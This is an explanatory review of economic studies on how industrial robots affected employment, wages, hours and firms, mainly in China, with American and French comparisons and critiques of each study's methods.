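Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that economists treat as local labour markets, from 1990 to 2007. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. This is about six fewer jobs per robot, including jobs lost in shops, construction and personal services because people spent less once factory incomes fell.

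The estimates changed as the work developed. *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 working paper, estimated effects of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points on employment and 0.25% to 0.5% on wages. In the 2020 version, extending the period to 2014 makes the employment effect about 40% smaller and the wage effect about 40% larger.

Later research challenged the result more seriously. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, studied the same 722 zones from 2005 to 2016 in five-year intervals. They found that robots reduced employment in the earlier intervals and raised it in the later ones. A 2023 commentary from ITIF, a Washington think tank, gives the size of the later effect in its title, *Each Industrial Robot Installed in Recent Years Created Between 13 and 16 Jobs*.

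The car industry accounts for most of the reversal that Chung and Lee found. American carmakers collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and then recovered. Because the method gives cars so much weight, their recovery could look like robots creating jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo ended their main period in 2007 to exclude the recession. The recovery probably explains part of the gain of 13 to 16 jobs per robot, which is hard to attribute to robots alone.

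The same kind of study can also give a different answer in another country. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) uses a shift-share measure for Germany and finds that new service jobs fully made up for the factory jobs that robots displaced.

### Comparing firms instead

Other researchers match each firm that bought robots to a similar firm that did not, for example one in the same industry and area, and compare how the two change after the purchase. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, did this for American factories from 2010 to 2022 and found that employment rose by about 15% in factories that adopted robots, relative to their matches.

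The non-adopters in that study lost jobs, which the researchers attribute to competition from the adopters. The robots therefore affected the comparison group too, and part of the 15% reflects the non-adopters' losses rather than the adopters' gains. Matching also cannot account for reasons to buy robots that are missing from the data, such as a large new order.

Researchers studying firms first have to find out which ones have robots. Surveys such as the CEES ask firms directly but reach few robot users. Customs records cover every importer in China and give a product code for each machine, and Ma and colleagues used them to measure robots in 296 prefectures. They argue that this is better than assuming robots are spread according to employment, which can assign robots to cities that have little use for them. But actual purchases depend more on local conditions than predicted ones do, so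 Ma and colleagues also need an instrument.

Customs records also miss any robot made in China, including those that foreign companies build there. Codes for welding robots appear in the data only from 2014. A factory that buys an imported robot through a trading company may not appear as the importer.

The codes may also cover machines that aren't robots. Ma and colleagues report an average of about 15 robots per 1,000 workers in 2010. Even if that covered only manufacturing workers, of whom China had more than 62 million, it would mean over 900,000 robots. The IFR's figures imply that about 50,000 were in use that year. Either the units are wrong or the codes include a lot of other machinery, so the size of any effect per robot in that study is unreliable.

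### Why a gap between cities is not a national total

All of these methods measure relative effects, meaning the difference between more and less exposed places or firms. Suppose that City A and City B are the whole country and that each starts with a million jobs. A perfect study finds that robots cost City A 40,000 jobs relative to City B. At least three different histories fit that finding:

| What robots did | City A | City B | Gap | Whole country |
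|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced workers in City A and had no effect on City B | −40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | −40,000 |
| Replaced workers in City A, and cheaper goods created jobs in City B | −10,000 | +30,000 | 40,000 | +20,000 |
| Replaced workers in City A, and City B's firms lost customers | −60,000 | −20,000 | 40,000 | −80,000 |

The data on the gap cannot show which history is true, because the method removes whatever happened to both cities.

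Estimating a national total requires a model of how places affect each other. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots make goods cheaper for customers everywhere, and robot owners across the country share the profits. Its assumptions include that robots cut costs by 30% and that each does the work of three people. Their local estimate, multiplied by the 120,000 robots added in the period, implies 756,000 lost jobs. The model reduces this to about 400,000, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and they advise more caution about the national figure than about the local one.

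Giuntella and colleagues found lower employment in more exposed Chinese cities, but they do not attempt this step. It would be harder for China, which exports much of what its robots help to make. Foreign customers get some of the benefit of cheaper goods, which leaves less to offset the losses at home, though some of the rivals that cut jobs are also abroad.

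## What happened to workers in the cities most exposed to robots?

Relative to workers elsewhere, workers in the Chinese cities most exposed to robots became less likely to have a job between 2010 and 2016, and those who kept one worked longer hours for lower hourly pay. The main evidence comes from Giuntella and colleagues, who followed 7,098 people through four rounds of the CFPS, in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016.

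Everyone in the sample was aged 16 to 59 in 2010 and belonged to the non-farm wage workforce. The estimates relate changes in each person's working life to the robots their city gained.

The table shows what happened when a city's robot exposure rose by one standard deviation, a unit explained below. Standard errors are in brackets. The pay and hours results cover only people with jobs and only the years up to 2014.

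| Outcome | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure |
|---|---|
| Has a job | −5.4 percentage points (1.2) |
| Unemployed | +4.3 points (0.8) |
| Outside the labour force | +1.2 points (0.7) |
| Hourly earnings | −7.8% (3.6) |
| Hours worked per month | +8.0% (1.9) |
| Annual earnings | +6.8% (5.9) |

On average, 81% of the sample had a job, so the 5.4-point fall in employment is a drop of about 7%. Most of that fall, 4.3 points, was a rise in unemployment, defined as having no job and having looked for one in the past month.

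Annual earnings did not change significantly, but the estimate is consistent with anything from a 5% fall to an 18% rise. It also leaves out everyone who lost a job. When people without work are counted as earning zero, hourly earnings fall by 13% to 24%.

The job losses are relative, because employment rose among the people sampled and the estimate implies that it rose less where robots spread faster. *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), an earlier version of the study with an almost identical sample, reports that 73% of the sample had a job in 2010. The average over all four survey rounds was 81%, which implies about 85% in the later three. Some of the rise may come from how the survey recorded work in 2010, because it is odd for more than a quarter of a sample of wage workers to have no job.

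### How large is one standard deviation?

The published article gives its main results per standard deviation of exposure, measured across both cities and survey years, and not per robot. *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (Giuntella and Wang, 2019), the first version of the study, reports that the average city gained 0.76 robots per 1,000 workers between 2000 and 2016. Shenzhen and Dongguan gained the most, at 5.5 and 4.9. Those two are outliers, and exposure was much lower in 2010 than in 2016, so one standard deviation is probably between half a robot and one robot per 1,000 workers, roughly what the average city gained over the whole boom up to 2016.

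On that scale, the job losses look too large for robots alone to explain. Suppose one standard deviation is one robot per 1,000 workers. In the average city in the survey, 41% of workers were in agriculture, so at most 590 of every 1,000 had the kind of job the study covers. A drop of 5.4 points among them is about 32 jobs lost per robot, compared with about six in Acemoglu and Restrepo's American estimate. For the Chinese figure to be six, one standard deviation would have to be about five robots per 1,000 workers, which is what Shenzhen and Dongguan gained in 16 years.

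Only 23% of the people in the 2022 sample worked in manufacturing in 2010. If all the lost jobs had been in manufacturing, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure would have eliminated almost a quarter of manufacturing jobs. Either most of the losses were outside manufacturing, or the estimate includes the effects of something besides robots.

Other machines may explain part of the measured effect. A factory that buys robot arms may also buy conveyors and dedicated equipment, which the IFR does not count, so exposure to robots may partly measure exposure to automation in general. The export slowdown may also explain part of the effect, to the extent that the controls for trade miss it. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

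### Who lost the most

The 2022 version gives separate estimates for different groups of workers, again for a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure.

| Group | Has a job (points) | Hourly earnings | Monthly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school or less | −8.7 (1.9) | −15.0% (5.5) | +14.1% (3.3) |
| High school | −3.4 (1.4) | −4.7% (6.2) | +13.7% (6.6) |
| Three-year college or more | −1.7 (1.2) | −2.3% (6.7) | +12.5% (4.7) |
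| Aged 16–24 in 2010 | −4.5 (2.4) | −2.3% (12.2) | +19.6% (8.2) |
| Aged 25–44 | −5.0 (1.2) | −10.7% (6.1) | +14.6% (3.8) |
| Aged 45–59 | −8.3 (2.1) | −8.0% (3.6) | +11.9% (5.1) |
| Men | −7.0 (1.8) | −11.2% (5.5) | +12.9% (3.9) |
| Women | −5.6 (1.4) | −6.6% (4.7) | +16.1% (4.4) |

The published estimates are somewhat smaller but follow the same pattern. Employment fell by 7.2 points among people with a middle school education or less. By age, it fell by 6.9 points among people aged 45 to 59 and by 4.1 points among those aged 25 to 44.

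Education made the clearest difference. In the 2022 version of the study, the gap in job losses between the least and most educated groups is 7 points, about three times its standard error. The gap between men and women is only 1.4 points. That gap and the one between older and middle-aged workers could easily be due to chance, although older workers did worse than middle-aged workers in each version of the study.

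Losses concentrated among people with little schooling would be expected if robots took over manual work, but they do little to rule out an ordinary factory slump, which also tends to hurt these workers most.

### Why did people work longer?

Giuntella and colleagues think people worked longer to make up for lower hourly pay. A pay cut makes each extra hour of work less rewarding, but it also makes workers poorer, so they need the money more. If the need for money is stronger, people work longer when pay falls, which economists call a backward-bending labour supply. The researchers add that this is more likely when workers expect the cut to be permanent, and that the greater risk of unemployment may also have pushed people to work more.

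The numbers fit this explanation. Someone who had earned 12 yuan an hour for 220 hours a month would now earn about 11.10 yuan an hour for 238 hours, so their monthly pay would still be about 2,640 yuan.

The longer hours and lower hourly pay fit other explanations just as well. An employer who pays a fixed monthly wage and lengthens the shift lowers hourly pay in proportion, and in that case the longer hours cause the lower pay. An employer with fewer workers, or with expensive new machines to keep running, might well do this, especially when workers have few other jobs to go to.

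Misreported hours could also create part of the pattern. The researchers calculate hourly pay by dividing earnings by hours, so anyone who overstates their hours appears to have lower hourly pay. The average change in hours would also look larger than it was if the people whose hours were shrinking were the most likely to lose their jobs, because they would drop out of the hours data.

If people worked longer to make up for lost pay, as the researchers suggest, hours should have risen most in the groups whose hourly pay fell most, but they did not. College-educated workers lost little pay and their risk of unemployment barely rose, yet their hours increased almost as much as those of the least educated. The youngest workers had the largest increase in hours and no clear loss of hourly pay. The estimates for single groups are imprecise, so these differences do not rule out the researchers'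 explanation, but they make it at least as likely that employers set longer shifts or that something else lengthened hours across whole cities.

The size of the increase is also uncertain. Giuntella and Wang estimated 3.6% in a wider sample of people aged 16 to 65, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The 2022 version put it at 14%, and the published article at 8%. The estimated effects on employment and hourly pay also shrank between the last two versions, but only by about an eighth. A small change in how the researchers scaled exposure could explain that.

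The larger drop in the hours estimate most likely comes from a change of sample. The 2022 version used 10,946 observations for hours, while the article used only the 9,310 that also had hourly and annual earnings. If removing 15% of the observations can change the estimate that much, the estimate depends heavily on which respondents the researchers include.

### Training and early retirement

Workers in more exposed cities were more likely to get job training, especially if they were young. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure raised the share of workers who had technical or job-related training in the past year by 1.1 points, from an average of 4.1%. The increase was 4.2 points among those aged 16 to 24, which more than doubled their rate, 1.4 points in the middle age group, and zero among workers over 45. Exposure had no measured effect on attendance at political and ideological classes,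 which teach no job skills, so it is less likely that exposed cities were simply offering more classes of every kind.

The researchers see the training as workers' response to competition from robots, which fits the fact that young people have longer to benefit from a new skill. But the survey also counts courses that employers pay for, so some of the increase may come from factories teaching young staff to run new equipment, one of the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. Not all of the training had to do with machines, since the category also includes foreign languages, accounting and driving. Training did not increase among workers over 45, who lost the most jobs.

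Older workers retired early more often, defined as before 50 for women and before 60 for men, but this accounted for very few of the jobs lost. For every 1,000 people aged 45 to 59, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure meant 69 fewer with jobs and 26 more outside the labour force, but only four more early retirees, compared with an average of 10. Most of those who left the labour force did so without retiring, at least by the survey's definition.

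### How well do the results hold up?

The employment result is the most robust. The 2022 version recalculates it in six ways, for example by allowing each region its own yearly changes or by accounting for foreign investment. The estimated fall in employment ranges from 5.7 to 9.9 points and is clearly different from zero in all six.

The published article also includes a comparison of just two years, 2010 and 2016, for 5,196 people who stayed in the same city. Employment fell by 10.1 points for each standard deviation of growth in exposure. The main results use a different unit, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but both show a fall in employment.

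In the 2022 version, electronics has 37% of the weight in the estimate, construction 23%, metal products 15% and cars only 7%. Leaving out electronics changes the estimated fall in employment from 6.2 points to 7.0, so a slump in that industry alone cannot explain the result. Construction is more of a worry because it uses very few robots. Its large weight means that the estimate depends partly on how cities with many builders fared compared with other cities, for whatever reason. None of the published checks leaves out construction.

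The pay results are weaker. They use earnings data for 3,874 people and stop at 2014, because a technical problem kept the 2016 survey from collecting income data from people who had stayed in the same job since 2014. In 2013, the year before the earnings data end, China had 127,193 industrial robots, according to VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025). That was 6% of the 2024 stock.

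In this smaller sample, European robot use only just passes the test of how well it predicts Chinese exposure, with a statistic of 12.4 against the usual minimum of 10. Hourly pay falls in all seven alternative calculations in the 2022 version, but the fall ranges from 4.6% to 15.7%, and four of the seven estimates could be due to chance. The largest estimate comes from a calculation in which the statistic is only 5.3. Leaving out electronics raises the statistic to 44 and gives a 7.2% fall in hourly pay, which is some reassurance. In the published comparison of 2010 with 2014, where the statistic is 24, pay falls by 3.4%. The checks support a fall in hourly pay but not a precise figure of 7.8%.

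People reported their own hours and earnings, and some of the answers are impossible. In the 2022 data, monthly hours go up to 744, which is every hour of a 31-day month, and the highest hourly wage is 12,512 yuan, compared with an average of 19. The results held when the most extreme 1% of hours and hourly earnings were capped. Capping limits the effect of extreme answers but doesn't correct ordinary mistakes, such as rounding a 44-hour week up to 50.

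Some people also dropped out of the survey. Those who answered all four rounds were almost three years older and had half a year less schooling than those who missed at least one. The researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out, and the main results held. They also found no sign that robots had led workers to move elsewhere.

### The earlier comparison of cities

Giuntella and Wang first used official yearbooks to compare 261 cities between 2000 and 2016, and found no clear effect of robots on total employment. In the sector the yearbooks treat as state-owned, which also includes foreign firms, a one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure lowered wages by 7.7%. It also lowered the share of the population employed in that sector by about a third of a standard deviation, though this estimate is only borderline statistically significant. Private employment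 did not clearly change.

Giuntella and Wang thought state-owned firms might have automated more because they received more innovation subsidies. But in Cheng and colleagues' survey, state-owned firms were if anything less likely to have robots. The yearbooks are also a poor source because they count only people with a local hukou as the city's population, which leaves out many of the migrants who work in the most exposed cities. Giuntella and Wang describe their estimates for registered unemployment as extremely large and urge caution.

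The yearbooks, unlike the CFPS, made it possible to test whether cities that later gained more robots were already changing differently between 1990 and 2000. The test showed no significant differences, but its standard error for wages is 11.7%, so a difference as large as the 7.7% effect could have gone unnoticed.

The 2019 version also linked robots to labour unrest, using incidents that the Hong Kong group China Labor Bulletin had collected, mostly from social media. In provinces with more exposure to robots, strikes and protests increased, especially those over layoffs. The evidence is only borderline for the total but clearer for layoff disputes. A general factory slump could also have caused both increases. The published article omits the strikes and the yearbook comparison, and relies on the survey of individuals.

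### Debt, births and children

The 2022 version also followed the workers' households. Families in exposed cities did not cut their spending, and their savings did not clearly change, but more of them borrowed. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure raised the share with debts other than a mortgage by 1.9 points, from an average of 19.5%. The amount owed per person rose by about 11%, although that estimate is not clearly different from zero when the researchers compare each household only with itself. The researchers conclude that families borrowed to maintain their standard of living, which is plausible where someone had lost a job.

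Robots had no measurable effect on marriage or divorce. Workers under 49 had 0.013 fewer children each (about one fewer child for every 77 workers), which is 1.2% below the average.

The findings on children are the hardest to interpret. The share of children taking tutoring or other after-school classes rose by 4.3 percentage points, from an average of 17.6%, but parents' spending on education did not measurably change. Relatives spent about 20 minutes more a week helping with homework, against an average of four and a half hours. This result also weakens when the researchers compare each child only with itself over time. The researchers suggest that parents were preparing their children to compete with robots.

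Children in exposed cities saw their parents on 0.4 more days a week, and in some families parents replaced grandparents as the main carers. Many parents in China work away from home, so a simpler explanation may be that some lost distant factory jobs and came back. Tutoring may also have spread faster in the richer coastal cities, which had the most robots, for reasons unrelated to robots. The published article does not include the household results.

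### Workers after 2016

Few studies extend the worker data beyond 2016, and the main one concerns mental health. *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health* uses the CFPS up to its 2018 round, which predates most of the robot build-up. It measures "industrial AI" by the density of robots in each city. It links more robots to better mental health and suggests that higher wages and shorter hours are part of the reason. Giuntella and colleagues found the opposite for both wages and hours.

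The extra survey round might explain some of the difference if workers adapted after 2016. But the study was designed to explain mental health, so it is weaker evidence on pay and hours. It treats them as steps between robots and wellbeing, and anything else that affects both, such as a city's growing prosperity, can make robots look beneficial. Later studies do not agree on health itself either. Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Industrial robots and worker health in China*, link robots to worse health among manufacturing workers in the same survey.

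## What happened to employment and pay in the firms that bought robots?

From 2001 to 2012, Chinese firms that bought robots added jobs and raised average pay. Studies of publicly listed companies in the 2010s mostly find the opposite. The two groups of studies identify robot use in different ways and cover different economic conditions, and both have trouble separating the effects of robots from changes already under way in the firms.

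### Firms that imported robots

Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China*, tracked the robots that individual firms imported from 2001 to 2012, when more than 80% of China's robots came from abroad. Firms that used robots became more productive, employed more people, paid higher average wages and gained market share. They conclude that firms passed part of their productivity gains on to workers. Lin and Li (2023), in *How Domestic and Foreign Industrial Robots Affect Manufacturing Employment*, report that Li, Wang and Bao (2021) also found that robots raised employment, using data on industrial firms from 2000 to 2013.

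China had about 97,000 robots in use at the end of 2012, less than 5% of the 2024 stock, so these results describe a small group of early adopters.

The evidence on why these firms bought robots is clearer than the evidence on how robots affected them. Freeman and colleagues found that when local minimum wages rose, firms adopted more robots, especially large firms and those whose work was routine or labour-intensive. Because no single firm sets the minimum wage, this finding is better evidence that labour costs drive adoption than the link between pay and robots in the CEES.

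Fan, Hu and Tang, in *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, compared firms in neighbouring cities on opposite sides of a provincial border. From 2004 to 2007, a higher minimum wage had almost no effect on robot adoption. From 2008 to 2012, a 10% rise in the minimum wage raised the probability that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points, which is large relative to the average probability of 0.19%. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, compared American factories across state borders and found that a 10% rise had a much smaller effect, about 8% of the average adoption rate.

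Researchers cannot use the minimum wage in the same way to measure how robots affected jobs and pay, because it changes both directly. A firm that has to pay more may cut staff whether or not it buys a robot. To isolate the effect of the robots, researchers need some other reason why one firm bought them and another did not.

### One robot, fifteen workers

In the 2020 working-paper version of *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, Freeman and colleagues estimate that one robot replaces about 15 workers. They also report that robots increased employment in the firms that used them. Both can be true because the replacement estimate is for a fixed level of output, while the employment result includes any growth in output.

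The figure of 15 workers per robot comes from a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its workers, machines and other inputs. Researchers fit the equation to data on many firms to estimate how much output an extra robot and an extra worker each add. If a robot adds as much as 15 workers, a firm could buy one, let 15 people go and still make the same amount.

By this estimate, a firm with 1,000 workers that installs 10 robots needs only 850 people to make what it made before. If it ends up with 1,100 workers, its output must have risen by about 29%, assuming each unit still takes the new, smaller amount of labour. Adopters did gain market share, so they were expanding relative to their competitors.

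The number of workers that one more robot replaces depends on how many workers and robots a firm already has. In the simplest common production function, output is proportional to *L^b* × *R^c*, where *L* is the number of workers, *R* is the number of robots, and *b* and *c* measure how strongly output responds to each. One more robot then replaces (*c*/*b*) × (*L*/*R*) workers. If *c*/*b* is 0.1, one more robot replaces 15 workers in a firm with 150 workers per robot, but only 3 once the firm has bought enough robots to have 30 workers per robot. An estimate from the years when robots were scarce therefore can't be applied to all two million robots that China had in 2024. Multiplying that number by 15 would give 30 million replaced workers, a quarter of the manufacturing workforce.

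Even for those years, the estimate of 15 workers replaced per robot may be too high. A robot that runs day and night can cover three shifts at one station, so to replace 15 people it would have to do the work of five on every shift, which is a lot for one arm. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed three workers per robot in their model of the United States. Well-managed firms with plenty of orders produce more from the same inputs and are also more likely to buy robots, so the estimate may include some of the effect of good management. It may also include the effect of conveyors and other equipment that firms install at the same time.

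### Growth that comes before the robot

The main doubt about the employment gains is whether robots cause firms to grow or firms that are already growing tend to buy robots. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, examined this with data on 57,110 French manufacturers from 1994 to 2013. Only 859 ever imported a robot, and these had on average 11 times as many employees as the rest.

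After a firm's first robot import, its employment was about 11% higher and its sales about 26% higher than those of firms that did not import robots, after adjusting for lasting differences between firms and shocks common to an industry. The robots may not have caused all of the difference, because the adopters' employment had already grown by about 9% relative to other firms over the five years before the purchase. Their employment lead stopped widening about a year after the robot arrived and then shrank.

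Bonfiglioli and colleagues therefore built a measure of each firm's exposure to robots that does not depend on its later orders:

1. For each narrow industry, they calculated how large a part of other firms' capital consisted of robots at the start of the period. A high figure means that robots suit the industry.
2. For each firm, they calculated the share of its 1994 workforce in occupations that robots can take over, such as welding, painting and assembly.
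3. They multiplied the two figures. A firm scores high only if robots suit its industry and it employs many people whom they could replace.

Firms with higher exposure were more likely to go on to import robots, and they lost jobs relative to less exposed firms. Employment at a typical maker of car parts would fall by 0.30 percentage points a year relative to a typical winemaker. Value added per worker rose with exposure, but sales did not clearly rise. Job losses seemed smaller in industries where customers switch easily between products, as the 100-worker example predicts, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

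Bonfiglioli and colleagues calculate that automation lowered employment at robot-importing firms by 2.81% a year relative to other firms, a rate that would leave a firm about a quarter smaller after ten years. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Exposure predicted almost exactly the same job losses among firms that never imported a robot. The researchers take this as support for their finding, because firms can also buy robots from French suppliers, which customs records miss. But it could also mean that exposure picks up something else that hurt firms with many welders and assemblers. Import competition is an obvious possibility, although the job losses did not shrink when the researchers controlled for each industry's imports and exports.

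The French results also suggest that studies of automation often disagree because they count different machines. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues used a wider set of machines, including those for lifting, loading and welding, to measure how well automation suits an industry, the effect on jobs was no longer distinguishable from zero. They use this to explain why Aghion and colleagues (2021), who measured automation by investment in industrial equipment, found that it raised employment in France. Chinese customs data could shift results in the same direction, because the robot counts that Ma and colleagues took from them are far too high to cover only robots.

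### Do Chinese instruments solve the problem?

Many Chinese studies address the French objection by predicting robot use in China from robot use in other countries, as Giuntella and colleagues do with Europe. Liu and Wang (2025), in *How Robot Adoption Affects Where People Work*, base their prediction on robot use in the United States. Lin and Li use the average for Brazil, Mexico, India and Indonesia, which had incomes and robot densities closer to China's.

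Lin and Li applied this method to manufacturing jobs in 277 prefectures from 2005 to 2015. One more robot per 1,000 manufacturing workers raised manufacturing's share of the economically active population by 0.0137 percentage points. In a city where 15% of the economically active population works in manufacturing, that is a gain of about one factory job per robot. But the share working in services fell by 0.0140 points, so on these estimates overall employment did not rise.

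Cities that later gained more robots had not already been adding manufacturing jobs faster between 1990 and 2000, and leaving out cars, electronics and plastics, which use the most robots, gave much the same result. But these checks do not rule out global demand as an explanation. If people all over the world start buying more phones, electronics makers in Brazil, the United States and China may all buy robots, and the Chinese ones will also hire, so the foreign robots would predict the hiring without having caused it.

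Bonfiglioli and colleagues ran a version of this test in France, replacing their measure of how well robots suit an industry with the number of robots in the same industry in the United States. They used IFR data for 13 broad manufacturing sectors. The estimated job losses disappeared, and the estimated effect on sales became large and clearly positive. They suspect that the sectors are too broad to separate the effects of robots from those of an industry doing well. Lin and Li also use IFR data, for 14 manufacturing industries.

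Lin and Li's own results also support the concern that European robots affect Chinese workers directly through trade, which would make instruments based on those robots less reliable. They found that robots in Germany, France, Italy, Sweden, Denmark and Finland affected Chinese factory jobs in two ways. As European factories automated, they bought more parts from China, which created jobs there, but they also made more finished goods at home, which reduced Chinese jobs. Because these effects work in opposite directions, it is hard to predict which way they bias a study of Chinese robots.

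Robot adoption abroad strongly predicts robot adoption in China in both studies. The usual measure of instrument strength is 472 in Lin and Li's study, even higher than in Giuntella and colleagues' estimate for employment. Lin and Li find more factory jobs, while Giuntella and colleagues find that people became less likely to work at all. Both findings can be true because they count different things. But strong prediction does not show that the instrument is unaffected by worldwide demand. The Chinese instruments correct for local shocks, such as an order that only one city's factories win, but largely not for shocks to a whole industry.

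### Sales taken from rivals

Even if robots caused the firms that bought them to grow, that growth would overstate the benefit to workers in general. Freeman and colleagues found that robot users gained market share, which other firms must have lost. In the earlier study of American factories by Adrianto and colleagues, the factories without robots lost jobs.

Among French firms active from 1994 to 2013, robot importers' share of manufacturing employment rose steadily to 8%, and their share of value added rose to 14%. Bonfiglioli and colleagues think adoption probably moved business away from other firms and eliminated further jobs there, but they did not estimate how many.

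Chinese exports grew quickly in the years that Freeman and colleagues studied, so the firms that bought robots probably took some sales from foreign rivals. The jobs that came from those sales were a gain for China. The researchers' comparison cannot separate those sales from sales taken from other Chinese factories.

Studies of listed companies usually lack data on which companies have robots, so their results include some of the job losses at rivals of the companies that automated. *How Do Industrial Robots Affect China's Labour Market?*, by Song and Zuoma, matches the IFR's industry figures for 2010 to 2019 to the accounts of listed manufacturers. Under this method, a company in an industry with many robots counts as exposed even if it has none. Its job losses then enter the results, though it may well have lost those jobs to a competitor that did automate.

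Song and Zuoma found that robots lowered net job growth because companies created fewer jobs and eliminated more. The effect also spread to the industries that supply those companies and the industries that buy from them. According to Lin and Li, Wang and Dong (2020) used a similar measure and also found that robots displaced labour at listed manufacturers. *The Impact of Industrial Robot Adoption on Labor Force Structure* reaches the same conclusion for 2011 to 2019, with losses concentrated among middle-skilled workers.

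The table compares these studies with those that observed robots in individual firms. It includes Cheng, Chen and Li (2018), who used the 2015, 2016 and 2018 rounds of the CEES in *Robots in China*.

| Study | Years | Where the robot data come from | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and colleagues | 2001–2012 | Each firm's robot imports | Higher |
| Li, Wang and Bao | 2000–2013 | Each firm's robots | Higher |
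| Cheng, Chen and Li | 2015–2018 | Survey of firms | Slightly lower |
| Wang and Dong | Published in 2020 | Estimated from industry figures | Lower |
| Song and Zuoma | 2010–2019 | Industry figures | Lower |
| *The Impact of Industrial Robot Adoption on Labor Force Structure* | 2011–2019 | Robot statistics matched to listed companies | Lower |

The method explains part of this pattern, but probably not all of it. Cheng, Chen and Li asked firms directly about their robots and matched users with similar non-users. They still found that robots had displaced 0.3% of labour overall, with unskilled workers more affected. They extrapolated the growth in robot investment to forecast displacement of 4.7% by around 2025. That forecast assumes that later robots would displace workers at about the same rate as the early ones, so it is not evidence of actual displacement in 2025.

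The other likely reason is timing. The positive results come from years when Chinese manufacturing was expanding quickly, so a firm that needed fewer people per unit could sell many more units. The negative results come from periods that include the export slowdown. Tian, Shi and Liu (2023), in *Smart Manufacturing and Labour Cost Stickiness*, offer evidence that robots affect workers more in bad times. They found that robots reduced the "stickiness" of labour costs, which is the tendency of those costs to fall less in a slump than they rise in a boom, usually because firms keep staff they expect to need again. When business worsened, firms that used robots cut more of their less-educated staff, reducing headcount rather than pay. The effect was stronger in private firms, in more competitive industries and where dismissing people was cheaper.

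If that is right, the same firm could show a gain in a study that ends in 2012 and a loss in one that runs to 2019. Company size may also matter. Tiedtke (2025) found in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups* that automation created jobs in small Portuguese firms and eliminated them in larger ones. Listed companies tend to be large. But the early Chinese importers were also disproportionately large, and they added jobs.

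None of these studies goes beyond 2019, when China had less than 40% of its 2024 stock of robots, and the mix of industries that buy them has changed since then.

### Pay

Freeman and colleagues found that average wages rose in firms with robots. Song and Zuoma found that wages fell, and they treat the fall as a direct cause of the job losses. This is puzzling, because lower pay should normally make a company more willing to hire. A simpler reading is that a fall in demand for labour reduced both jobs and wages.

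A firm's average wage can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a firm has 50 production workers on 3,000 yuan a month and 50 technicians and office staff on 6,000, so the average is 4,500. If robots replace 30 of the production workers, the average for the remaining 70 people rises 14%, to about 5,140 yuan. This effect may explain some of the increase that Freeman and colleagues found, since firms that adopt robots often shift towards more skilled staff. Their result therefore does not establish that welders who kept their jobs earned more.

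Company pension contributions are another indicator of employment and pay, because employers pay them in proportion to their wage bill. In *The Rise of Robots and Regional Pension Insurance Revenue*, Lin, Zeng and Xiang found that listed companies' contributions began to fall after a sharp rise in their exposure to robots. Each step up the researchers' ranking by exposure lowered contributions by about 4%. They attribute this to declines in hiring and wages, which were larger for production staff and less educated workers.

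The same researchers found that in provinces where robot use was one standard deviation higher, the pension fund for urban employees took in about 10% less, mainly because the number of contributors fell by almost the same percentage. Some production workers found new jobs, which reduced the loss. The result suggests that other employers in the scheme did not hire all the workers the companies no longer needed, although people who moved to another province would also drop out of the local count.

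Guo and Feng (2026), in *Wages and Labour in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, matched IFR data to the China Household Finance Survey and found that robots raised the wage rate but lowered labour income and participation in work. This could happen if low-wage workers stopped working, which would raise the average wage rate among those who remained. The higher wage rate conflicts with Giuntella and colleagues' finding that hourly pay fell, though that is one of the weaker results in their study.

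The best-supported finding is that production workers and less-educated staff did worse than their colleagues. It is still unclear whether pay rose or fell for the typical worker who stayed at an automating firm, and finding out would require data on the same employees before and after the robots arrived.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share, the part of a firm's value added that goes to its workers, has declined in many countries since the early 1980s. The Philadelphia Fed's *How the Policy-Induced Price of Industrial Robots Affects Labor Shares* cites an estimate of a 5-percentage-point drop. Economists often blame automation, but few have measured how much of the decline it caused.

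Freeman and colleagues found that robots raised both productivity and average wages, and concluded that workers received part of the gain. Labour's share of value added could still have fallen, because a firm's labour share equals its average wage divided by its value added per worker, and so falls if wages rise proportionally less than productivity. For example, if robots raise value added per worker from 200,000 to 240,000 yuan a year and the average wage from 80,000 to 88,000, labour's share falls from 40% to about 37%.

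In France, exposure to robots raised value added per worker but had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on labour's share. Bonfiglioli and colleagues suggest that automation takes income from production workers but also requires engineers and managers, whose salaries also count as labour income. In their model, these effects can roughly cancel out when a firm has automated few tasks, but labour's share falls once it has automated enough of them.

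Labour's share also depends on what firms do with the money they save. French firms more exposed to robots became more productive without clearly selling more, and Bonfiglioli and colleagues think they may have kept part of the saving as a higher profit margin. In China, *The Impact of Industrial Robot Adoption on Labor Force Structure* identifies stronger market power as one of the ways robots changed employment at listed companies. When a firm keeps the saving as profit, its workers lose the productivity effect.

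Labour's share of an industry's value added can fall even if it stays the same in every firm. French robot importers produced nearly twice as much value added per worker as other manufacturers, based on their shares of employment and value added. Unless they also paid nearly twice as much per worker, a smaller share of their value added went to workers, and each sale that moved to them from a competitor lowered the industry's average. A study that measures labour's share only inside firms with robots would miss this effect.

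## Did some regions of China lose more than others?

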